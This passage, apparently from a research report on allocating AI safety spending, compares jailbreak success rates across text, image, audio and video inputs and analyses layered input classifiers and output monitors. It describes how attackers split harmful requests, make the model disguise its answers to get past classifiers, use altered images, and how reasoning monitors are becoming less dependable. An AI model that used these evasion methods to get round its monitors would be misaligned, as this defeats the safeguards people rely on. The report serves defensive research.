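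Fast repair does little against such a group. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker's benefit stops when the defender repairs the system, but instructions for making a weapon remain useful after the lab has fixed the flaw. Giving the attacker a fixed gain B for winning the race, instead of a benefit that lasts 1/μ, changes the condition for deterrence to

m ≥ rB/c_A.

The repair rate no longer affects the result, so a shared response team offers no advantage. With r, c_A and m all equal to 1, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.5 if B is 4 and 0.9 if B is 100. In the second case, the lab would have to find flaws 100 times as fast to deter the attack.

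Raising costs can still stop an attacker who cannot be deterred, because even a determined group has limited money, skill and time. If the group can put in only one unit of effort in this game, its chance of success is 1/(1 + m), however much it values the prize. Raising m from 1 to 9 cuts that chance from 50% to 10%. In the running example, a break cost of $100,000 would probably stop a group with only $20,000. The lab should therefore compare its break cost with what the most dangerous attackers could spend, rather than with what they would gain.

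Forcing an attacker to make more attempts also gives the lab more chances to notice the attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker then succeeds before losing the account about 17% of the time. If better safeguards reduce the success rate to 0.001 per attempt, this falls to about 2%. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can open new accounts. With 20 accounts whose results are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 97% with the weaker safeguards and 33% with the stronger ones. Against this attacker, checking who opens an account may help as much as another input filter, and it protects every channel at once.

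## Are images, audio and video easier to attack than text?

Measurements only partly support the idea that images, audio and video are easier to attack than text. The weakest-link view depends on some input channels being much easier to attack than others, and its supporters usually suspect the newer ones. Jain and colleagues write that safety training is commonly strongest for text, and that images, audio and video give attackers other routes for the same request. But differences between channels are small in some of the most careful comparisons, and text is sometimes the weakest. The largest reported gaps come from comparing plain text with images or recordings that an attacker has altered.

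### One request in four formats

The simplest test keeps the words of a request and changes only the format. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), mostly from Duke University, did this with 200 harmful requests and six models. They sent each request once in every format the model accepted: text, a picture of the text, synthetic speech, and a video combining the picture and the speech. A separate model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests refused. Video has two rows because the team sent the soundtrack in two ways. A dash means the model does not accept the format.

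| Format | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 97 | 99 | 92 | 92 | 96 | 93 |
| Image | 97 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 71 | 96 |
| Audio | 95 | 99 | 95 | 93 | – | – |
| Video with its soundtrack | 94 | 92 | 92 | 91 | – | – |
| Video, soundtrack sent separately | 98 | 94 | 93 | 90 | – | – |

With 200 requests, a rate near 92% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance could explain most of the differences between formats on the same model. Across the four models that accept every format, refusal rates average 95–96% for text, images and audio, and 92–94% for video. The one low figure, GPT-4o's 71% for images, is misleading because empty outputs did not count as refusals and none of the model's answers to image requests gave full harmful help.

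*The Alignment Curse*, by researchers at Oxford and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gives a similar result for plain speech. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, five models averaged 0.04 when given 100 harmful requests as text and 0.05 when given them as speech.

Other tests of plain requests did find a gap. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) of Hanyang University in Seoul tested three open models, one each from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families, on 13 kinds of harmful request. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced harmful content instead of refusing. Putting the whole instruction into an image raised the success rate by 11.6 percentage points compared with text alone. They also compared this method with three attacks that already put part of the request into an image. Over all 156 comparisons, the success rate rose in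 126, and the average rise was 7 points. The average rise was 3.7 points for the Qwen model and more than twice that, 9.3 points, for the LLaVA model.

Tests with plain requests may not show much about what a more persistent attacker can do, so Wang and colleagues also ran automated conversations of up to ten turns. The attacker sent only text in some conversations and rotated through every format the model accepted in others. They compared the two approaches across two attack methods, six models and two definitions of success. Of the 24 comparisons, 18 showed no clear difference, and in the other six the attacker did better with text alone. Averaged over the models, one method obtained full harmful help in 28.5% of conversations with text alone and 24.0% with rotation. The other method did so in 27.5% and 24.1%, respectively.

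Every picture, recording and video in the test contained text that the attacker had written, so the results don't cover photographs or sounds that are dangerous in themselves.

### Attacks designed by people

*Same Model, Different Weakness*, by staff at Appen, a company that sells data annotation and red-teaming, is the most detailed comparison of text with images. It tested four models on 363 attack scenarios written by experienced red-teamers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, both in US English and Mexican Spanish. Nine people for each language rated the answers for harm from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

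| Model | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Overall, text-only attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time and attacks with an image 24.4%. The only clear difference in English was for Pixtral Large, where text-only attacks succeeded about 10 percentage points more often. Success rates depended far more on the model than on whether the attack included an image. The most vulnerable model was Pixtral Large in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish.

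Appen has a commercial interest in showing that models need more testing, but this would not obviously lead it to favour text over images. The test's design is a bigger concern, because 211 of the 363 versions with an image kept the harmful request in the text and added a harmless image. These versions test whether adding an image distracts the model. Only the other 152 moved harmful material into the image, so the small overall difference could hide a larger one for those requests.

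Another concern is the low bar for success, since a rating of 2 means only minor, negligible harm. A test of the previous generation of models allows a check on this. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used the same 363 scenarios in English and published the full distribution of ratings. Their figures can be recalculated to count only answers rated "very" or "extremely" harmful:

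| Model | Any harm, text only | Any harm, with image | Very or extremely harmful, text only | Very or extremely harmful, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 36% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% | 17% | 24% |

The stricter standard lowers every rate but does not change the order of the channels. Text was easier to attack than images for three of these models, by a wide margin for GPT-4o, and images were easier to attack for the fourth.

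### From text to speech

Attackers have had years to develop text jailbreaks and much less time to work on audio. They may not need audio methods if text jailbreaks also work when read aloud. *The Alignment Curse* tested three existing text methods, the same three converted to speech, and four methods designed for audio. The table gives the average harmfulness score across four open models and a version of GPT-4o.

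| Method | As text | As speech |
|---|---|---|
| Text method A | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Text method B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Text method C | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Best two audio methods | – | 0.62 each |
| Other two audio methods | – | 0.24 and 0.23 |

Converted text attacks thus did about as well as purpose-built audio attacks, and the best of them did better. But all three were less effective spoken than written. On all five models, the most successful text attack beat the most successful audio attack, with an average of 0.88 against 0.76, so text was easier to attack through for an attacker who could choose.

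An attacker may not be able to choose the input type, for example when a voice assistant accepts only speech. The two best audio methods would not work on such a product because they also need text input. To test this case, the researchers took text jailbreaks that had worked on one model, Qwen3-Omni, and played them as speech to the other four. The three text methods had average scores of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.48, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 for the two methods that need only audio. Leaving out text input therefore does not protect a product from attacks developed in text.

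The researchers explain the transfer by the way these models are built. Training teaches a model to represent a spoken sentence much like the same sentence in writing. Let P_text and P_audio be the probability distributions of the model's internal representations for the two versions of an attack. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is zero if they are identical. If it is at most δ, the probabilities of a harmful answer satisfy

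|P(harmful answer to speech) − P(harmful answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

The same limit applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1, so it can be compared with the measured gaps. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 1, so the formula no longer rules out any gap.

| Model and method | Estimated δ | Largest gap the formula allows | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, method B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
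| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, method A | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, method C | 3.33 | no limit | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, method B | 3.40 | no limit | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, method A | 3.13 | no limit | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, method C | 3.37 | no limit | 0.47 |

The gaps fit the formula, although six cases on two models are a weak test. Method C depends on detailed formatting that is lost when a machine reads it aloud, which probably explains its high divergence on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. InteractiveOmni represents speech and text differently whatever the method, and all three attacks lose about half their effect or more on it.

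If a model treats speech and text alike, text jailbreaks carry over to speech, but learned refusals should too. The low scores for plain requests in both formats fit this. A lab that improves a model's understanding of speech may therefore make audio about as safe as text.

### Video, and what the labs publish

There is less evidence about video than about the other formats. In Wang and colleagues' test of plain requests, models refused video requests less often than requests in other formats, by 2 or 3 percentage points on average. In the tests by D'Incà and colleagues described earlier, three of four undefended models refused harmful videos more often than harmful images, but the videos and images came from different benchmarks. Neither result is a good reason to give video a large share of a safety budget.

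The labs could fill this gap, since they can test their own models in every format. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test with harmful requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the one decline, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. But the card does not report jailbreak results separately for each type of input, so it does not show whether an image makes a determined attack easier.

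### Attacks that cause wrong answers

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) of Boston University tested speech, on-screen text and typed text in one experiment. They added a misleading statement to a video or to the question about it, and counted an attack as successful if the model chose the wrong answer that the statement suggested. The experiment did not test whether models gave harmful help, so these rates should not be pooled with the others, but they show how differently models respond to the same message in different channels. The table gives the results for 1,585 multiple-choice questions.

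| Model | Typed text | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

Typed text was the most effective channel against two of the models, and on-screen text was the most effective against the other two. The models chose the suggested wrong answer 10–18% of the time without any attack, so not all of the answers counted as successful attacks are due to the attack.

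The ranking also depended on the questions. On a second benchmark, where models had to name an object instead of choosing among sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the misleading message at most 3% of the time in any channel. Typed text was no longer the most effective channel on this benchmark, and on-screen text worked best for questions about sounds. So the weakest channel varied even within one lab's models and one type of attack.

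### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing attacks that took different amounts of effort. *Beyond Text*, whose authors all work for the testing company Enkrypt AI, reports some of the largest gaps. It tested 1,900 harmful prompts on four models that accept images and three that accept audio, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, altered images succeeded up to 89% of the time against Meta's Llama 4 models, and altered audio succeeded up to 75% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The text prompts used for comparison were plain requests, which almost always failed.

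Text attacks also succeed often when attackers put effort into them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain text requests obtained full harmful help 3.1% of the time, but the best text method did so for 75% of requests within ten tries. The attacker's skill also mattered. On a set of 50 requests, replacing the AI model that wrote the attacks raised one method's average success from 25% to 69%. Comparing plain text with altered images therefore mixes the effect of the channel with that of the alteration. *Beyond Text* provides a cleaner measure of the channel's effect because it includes results for unaltered speech. Such speech succeeded 25% of the time against the audio version of GPT-4o and 19% against Gemini 2.5 Pro on the weapons questions, which suggests a real weakness in those models' audio channels.

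Two studies of Gemini 3 Flash found opposite effects. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the model's refusals of harmful requests fell by about 22% when the input changed from text to a multimodal version. Wang and colleagues tested the preview version and found that it refused 96% of requests sent as pictures and 92% of those sent as text. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of prompts. A picture of a written request keeps the exact words, while a multimodal prompt can convey the same intent less directly. On the four open models in *MMAligner*, refusals fell by an average of 32%, and two older LLaVA models refused fewer than 5% of the harmful multimodal requests.

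A model can also look safe because it does not understand the input. Chen and Ghadiyaram found that misleading speech barely affected the model PandaGPT, which chose the suggested answer 25.3% of the time without the speech and 25.8% with it. They attribute this to its poor speech recognition. The apparent robustness would probably disappear if the model's speech recognition improved. Tests of harmful requests have the same problem, because a model that misses half the words may refuse or give a useless answer.

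*MMAligner* checked whether models answer multimodal requests because they fail to notice the harmful intent. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged the text and multimodal versions to have the same intent in 97–99% of cases. The models could recognise the danger when asked about it, but still refused the multimodal versions less often. This is stronger evidence of a gap in safety training than the fall in refusals alone.

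Refusals can also rise for reasons that have little to do with understanding. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) measured how ten models responded to harmful text paired with different kinds of image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of the requests without an image and 88–99% with one, even when the image was blank. Since a blank image contains nothing dangerous, the model seems to become more cautious whenever it receives a picture. This makes its image channel look safer in a test of harmful requests, but it could also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

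The way researchers score answers can also hide a gap between text and speech. *The Alignment Curse* used both a search for refusal phrases and the harmfulness score. Based on the search, the three text methods succeeded 98% of the time as text and 94% as speech, but their average harmfulness scores were 0.80 for text and 0.59 for speech. The models rarely refused in either format, but their harmful answers were less useful when the request was spoken.

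Finally, an average can hide the failures that matter most to a lab. In *Beyond Text*, most kinds of altered audio succeeded less than 10% of the time on general harmful requests, but some succeeded about 75% of the time on weapons questions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared six types of harm in audio requests. Most models gave unsafe answers more often than their own average on privacy and psychological harm, and less often on physical and financial harm. Because the weak subjects differ between the two papers, a lab can't rely on a channel's average score. It would need to compare channels separately on each type of request it fears most.

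*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that it remains unclear which weaknesses are specific to audio, because studies use different models, prompts, attack budgets and definitions of success.

### A ranking that changes with the model

The evidence does not support a general ranking of channels by how easy they are to attack. Images are a weak point of several open models, particularly older ones, and some commercial models have been clearly easier to attack through images or speech than through text. Other commercial models show little difference or are weaker on text, so a lab would have to test its own model to find its weakest channel.

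It would also have to repeat the test with each new version. The two Appen studies used the same English scenarios on successive models from four companies:

| Company | 2025 study: text only | 2025 study: with image | 2026 study: text only | 2026 study: with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30.1% | 8.4% | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 7.0% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| Mistral | 63.6% | 61.2% | 55.4% | 45.5% |
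| Alibaba | 31.9% | 45.4% | 30.5% | 31.9% |

In English, the order of the companies stayed the same, but the gaps between channels changed. OpenAI's text rate fell by 12 points while its image rate more than doubled, so a lab that had seen only the 2025 figures and spent all its money on text would have missed the change. Alibaba's 14-point weakness on images almost disappeared. Some of this may be due to the studies using different groups of raters, and Alibaba's two models come from different product lines.

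Research on open models also suggests that these gaps are unstable. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%. On the newer but smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, every kind of image raised the refusal rate.

A seemingly minor technical change might reverse a difference between text and images. Lee and colleagues measured whether models were more likely to believe a passage in text or in an image, on a scale from −100 for text to 100 for images. When they prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way another model does, without retraining it, its score moved from 10 to −37. The experiment tested trust in evidence, and nobody has shown the same effect for harmful requests. Still, the result is a reason to retest the image channel after changing how a system processes images.

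These success rates measure how easy each channel is to attack after the labs' past spending, most of which probably went to text. They don't measure how much it costs to protect a channel. If text is no safer than audio despite the extra spending, it may be expensive to protect, or attackers may be better at attacking it. The running example instead assumes that text is cheaper to protect, with a unit of spending raising the break cost by $10,000 for text and only $2,000 for audio or video.

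Suppose, still using invented numbers, that each unit spent on text also adds only $2,000 to the cost of an attack. The best division of the 135 units is then about 38.6 each on text, audio and video and 19.3 on images, which makes an attack through any channel cost about $77,000. If the lab keeps to its original plan and spends only 10 units on text, an attacker can get in through text for $20,000. With an even split, the cheapest attack would have cost $67,500. The assumption that text is cheap to protect may be the most dangerous one in the example to get wrong.

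### Whether channels fail together

A lab also needs to know whether an attack that fails in one format would succeed in another. Text jailbreaks can also work when spoken, which suggests that text and speech often share weaknesses. Where they do, an audio filter does little to stop an attacker who can type the same request, while better refusals in the shared model would protect both.

Text and images may share fewer weaknesses. *Same Model, Different Weakness* reports that switching from English to Spanish cut the odds of a successful attack to between 0.45 and 0.61 times the English odds for the five main verbal strategies, but raised them to 1.58 times the English odds for attacks that used a harmful picture. If the same flaw caused both kinds of failure, the odds should have changed in the same direction. The Appen team concludes that verbal and visual failures have different mechanisms.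 Weaker translations could explain why the verbal attacks succeeded less often, but they would not explain the increase for visual attacks.

Pictures of text seem to fall between the two. According to *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, models given a harmful picture and a neutral question refused 10–93% of the time, depending on the model. When the picture contained harmful text, they refused 61–100% of the time, apparently because reading the words activated their safety training on text. Typed, spoken and photographed versions of the same words therefore probably tend to succeed or fail together, while a picture whose danger is not in words is probably a more separate risk.

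Two formats can have similar success rates even if different requests succeed in each. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 8% of Wang and colleagues' written requests and 5% of their spoken ones. If the spoken failures were all among the written ones, an attacker who tried both formats would avoid a refusal on 8% of requests. If there was no overlap, the figure would be 13%. To measure the overlap, a lab should record the result of each request in every format. It should then report the share of requests that succeed in at least one format, along with the average for each format.

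## Do output monitors fail when input defences fail?

An output monitor makes up for weak input safeguards only if it stops the attacks they let through. Some attacks or flaws defeat both layers, and the more of these there are, the less protection the monitor adds. Published tests suggest that monitors built for one narrow kind of harm can add a lot of protection, while general-purpose ones sometimes add very little. Few of these tests used images and none measured audio, so the evidence is thinnest for the channels where a lab might most want a monitor.

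### How much overlap a lab can afford

In the running example, whose numbers are all invented, moving 27 units of the budget to a monitor left every input channel with a break cost of $80,000 instead of $100,000 and gave the monitor one of $54,000. Let ρ be the share of the monitor's protection that common failures remove. If the costs of defeating the two layers otherwise add up, the system's break cost in thousands of dollars is

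80 + 54(1 − ρ).

This drops below the original 100 when ρ exceeds 0.63, and from that point the lab would do better without the monitor.

The limit doesn't depend on how many units the lab moves. A unit adds about $740 to every channel if the lab spreads it over the inputs, and $2,000 × (1 − ρ) if the lab spends it on the monitor. The two are equal at a ρ of 0.63. A more cost-effective monitor can tolerate more overlap:

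| Protection from each unit spent on the monitor | Highest ρ at which the monitor is worth buying |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.26 |
| $2,000 | 0.63 |
| $4,000 | 0.81 |
| $20,000 | 0.96 |

The overlap probably differs between channels. Suppose ρ is 0.2 for text, images and video but 0.8 for audio, because the monitor often misses the harm in answers to spoken requests. If the lab keeps the cost of breaching each input channel at $80,000, an attacker can get through by audio for $90,800, which is less than it would cost without a monitor. Audio's own safeguards therefore matter more when the monitor is weak on audio. If the lab spends 50 of the remaining 108 units on audio, 34 on video, 17 on images and 7 on text, the cost of an attack by any route rises to about $111,000.

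When the lab adjusts its spending in this way, the limit of 0.63 applies to the average of ρ over the channels, weighted by what each channel costs to protect. Text has a weight of 7%, images 19%, and audio and video 37% each. Even if the monitor lost no protection on text and images, it would be a bad purchase if it lost more than 85% on audio and video. The lab would therefore learn very little from a text-only test about whether to buy the monitor.

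### Anthropic's first classifiers

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the first system, from 2025, Sharma and colleagues designed an input classifier and an output classifier to compensate for each other's weaknesses. The output classifier read only the answer, so they trained the input classifier to block requests for coded answers. The output classifier therefore depended on the input classifier to stop those requests. If a request hid its purpose well enough to pass the input check and also asked for a disguised answer, both checks would fail.

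Participants in the red-teaming programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than 30. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grading, for example with long answers full of loosely related detail. Sharma and colleagues comment that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component", which in this case was the grading. Anthropic has since qualified the result in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

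The prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

As described earlier, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. If the output classifier by itself were exactly as good as the input classifier, it would let through one attack in seven, and independent failures would have produced a final rate of about 0.3%. The measured 0.5% would then imply a correlation of 0.125 between the two classifiers' failures. If the output classifier was better than that by itself, the correlation was higher. (A correlation between failures is not the same as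 ρ, which is a share of the attacker's cost.)

A lab could directly measure how much the failures of its input filter and output monitor overlap. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues point out that a successful attack must both get a harmful answer from the model and get past the guardrail, and they measure the guardrail's misses separately from the success of the whole attack. A lab could record how often its output monitor misses harmful answers with the input filter switched off, and again for the attacks that get past the filter. If the monitor misses a larger share of harmful answers from the attacks that get past the filter, the two layers tend to fail on the same attacks.

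### From two checks to one

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, which the input classifier missed. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier. An attacker could use both methods together.

Disguise also makes the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack left the model little better than guessing and the second preserved about half of its advantage. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

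Both weaknesses led Anthropic to the exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. The pieces of a split request often become recognisable when the model starts to reassemble them, and a code word is easier to spot next to the request that defines it. Two later versions reduced the computation needed by using a less demanding monitor to screen all traffic. The table compares the three new systems with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design. An attack counts as a serious breach if it gets answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

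| System | Red-teaming queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per million queries | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

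With so few breaches, luck could explain some of the differences. If the first exchange classifier were no more secure than the separate checks, testers would have found two breaches or fewer about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three new systems combined, which had eight breaches in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. Reading the whole exchange therefore probably helps, although the guarded models, the questions and the rewards for testers also changed between tests. The data do not show that the final system is more secure than the two before it.

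Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the person who found the one serious breach spent 30 hours. If an hour of this work costs $100, a figure assumed for illustration, the breach cost about $174,000 across all the red-teamers but only $3,000 for its finder. A lab estimating break cost from a bounty programme has to decide whether it is more worried about an attacker with average luck and skill or the best of a large group.

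Nobody in the programme found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions, even at half the usual detail. Four attacks had done so against the separate checks, after an average of 27 hours, and one had against the first exchange classifier, after 100 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Later results are also mixed. The AI Security Institute's automated technique breaks the best-defended systems, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 with its cheaper toolkit.

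Cunningham and colleagues do not mention images or audio. Some participants in the 2025 programme tried pictures containing text, but the main results combine these attempts with the rest. The figures therefore mostly describe text, which has the smallest weight in the running example.

### Monitors with different blind spots

In Anthropic's final system, the probe examines the model's internal activity, while the classifier examines the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, although all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A second monitor is therefore more useful if it works from different evidence.

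This evidence is about whether two monitors fail on the same attacks, but a lab that wants to compensate for a weak image channel has to worry about whether its monitor misses what the input safeguards miss. A probe shares the model's encoders, and a classifier that reads only the answer is easier to fool with coded language, so a lab with several input channels may need both.

General-purpose output checks can miss nearly everything that a model's own refusals miss. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six open models, using undisguised unsafe requests. Without a defence, the models failed to reject 18.5% of the requests on average. This fell to 17.7% when a separate safety model, LlamaGuard, checked the answers, and to 16.8% when each model checked its own. LlamaGuard stopped only 5% of what had got past the models and self-checking stopped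 9%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's output classifier on the attacks that reached it.

One likely reason is that the models had already refused the clearly harmful requests. The remaining cases were debatable, and a general-purpose checker may classify harm by much the same criteria as the model it checks. Anthropic trained its classifiers on detailed rules for one narrow subject, so they could detect harm that the model's general training had missed. If this is right, a lab can reduce the failures that a model and its checker share by more precisely defining the harm it fears most.

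### Altered images and hidden text

Sun and colleagues tested an output filter, input safeguards and the two together against image-based attacks. The filter was GPT-3.5, which read only the answer and checked it against a list of harms. For altered images, the input safeguard was a cleaning step such as JPEG compression, which removes much of the attacker's alteration. For images containing text, the safeguard was text recognition or an instruction to check for such text. The table shows attack success rates, with compression as the cleaning step. The ranges cover four strengths of alteration, and a dash means no test was run.

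| Attack and model | No defence | Input safeguard only | Output filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image, MiniGPT-4 | 47.5–85% | 22.5–35% | 2.5–5% | 0–5% |
| Text in an image, MiniGPT-4 | 64% | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| Text in an image, GPT-4o | 32% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| Typed text, MiniGPT-4 | 40% | – | 34% | – |
| Typed text, GPT-4o | 40% | 38% | 22% | 28% |

Choosing the best cleaning method for each strength of alteration lowers the range in the top row to 0–2.5%. For text in images, the paper's summary gives a success rate of about 8% with both defences together, but its detailed results give 14% and 20%. The 8% figure is for the filter alone on GPT-4o.

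In 160 attempts with altered images, 113 attacks succeeded without a defence and six with the filter. The filter never processed the image, so the alteration that misled the model could not directly mislead the filter. Adding compression reduced the six to three, about as expected if the two defences failed independently. But adding another cleaning method instead gave about eight successes, more than with the filter alone, so the numbers are too small to confirm independence.

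The attacker also altered the images to defeat only the model, not the filter. Research has shown that attackers can defeat layered safeguards one after another, so this test probably overstates how well the combination would work against someone who knew about both layers.

The same filter was much less effective against the other attacks. It stopped 53–75% of the successful attacks that used text in images, and only 15–45% of those that used typed text. Its poor performance on typed text, the usual input channel, more likely comes from the definition of harm. The filter's list included legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary help. In these tests, the filter's benefit seems to have depended more on the kind of request than on whether the attacker used an image.

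On GPT-4o, adding the input safeguard to the filter seemed to worsen the results for both typed text and text in images. The difference was only three of 50 questions in each case, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Running costs and false refusals

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that further safety training is expensive at the start but adds little to the cost of each answer. Many defences that avoid such training need several model calls to check a single request. Sun and colleagues list typical delays of less than 0.01 seconds for compressing an image, 0.2–0.5 seconds for recognising text in it, and 1–3 seconds for a language-model filter.

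A monitor that is cheaper to run can be worth buying even if it shares many failures with the input defences. Anthropic's final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the 2025 design. If computing were a monitor's only cost, the same saving would raise protection per unit in the running example from $2,000 to about $57,000. The monitor would then be worth buying until common failures removed almost 99% of its protection. The real limit would be lower because the lab also pays for training data and testing, and false refusals inconvenience its users.

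The final system would refuse about 500 of every million ordinary requests, compared with about 3,800 additional refusals for the later version of the 2025 system. The new design explains only part of this difference, because the rebuilt version of the old system would refuse only about 730. Refusal rates also vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A chemist may therefore see far more refusals than the average user.

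The filter that Sun and colleagues tested against prompt injection is at the other extreme, with a false alarm rate of 69%. GPT-3.5 sorted text messages into spam and ordinary messages, and the filter checked each one for hidden instructions. Ordinary messages often contain phrases such as "please call me", which the filter could mistake for an attack. Telling the filter what the task was raised the false alarm rate to 79%. Four of the five attack methods had succeeded only 4–14% of the time without any filter, so users would have had many ordinary messages blocked for a small gain in safety. The result is weak evidence about monitors that check answers for dangerous knowledge, but it shows how badly a filter can do when harmless material looks like an attack.

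### What a filter cannot tell apart

Some attacks would get past even a very well-trained monitor. Suppose one request sets up a code in which a harmful answer has exactly the same text as a harmless answer to another request. A monitor that reads only the answer can't tell them apart, so it must either block both or allow both.

An exchange classifier avoids this dilemma if it can understand the code. It might fail if it is much less capable than the model it guards, which limits how much a lab can save by using a small monitor. It might also fail if the user set up the code in an earlier conversation that the classifier doesn't read. On a multimodal system, the code could also be in a picture or recording, so a monitor that reads only text would again have to judge the answer without its context.

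Splitting a task causes a different problem. If each piece looks exactly like an ordinary request, a monitor can flag the pieces only as often as it flags ordinary requests. Let r be the share of ordinary requests that it refuses and N the number of pieces. If its decisions are independent, the probability that it flags at least one piece is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

With 20 pieces and a refusal rate of 0.05%, the monitor has about a 1% chance of flagging at least one piece. For an even chance, it would have to refuse 3.4% of ordinary requests, almost 70 times as many. The lab could instead look for suspicious combinations across a user's conversations, but an attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts.

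The attacker also has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, and a single missing answer may ruin the result. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-step process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a rate based on their most successful red-teamer. If there are ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the attacker completes the process only 0.6% of the time. Repeated attempts remove much of this protection, since two independent tries at each step raise the figure to 17%.

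These limits apply to every input channel. If typed and spoken requests lead to the same disguised answer, the monitor misses it in both cases, so the attacker can choose whichever channel has the weaker input safeguards.

### Monitoring the model's reasoning

A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning could catch some of these attacks, because a model may write out the real request as it decodes a disguised one. But this kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

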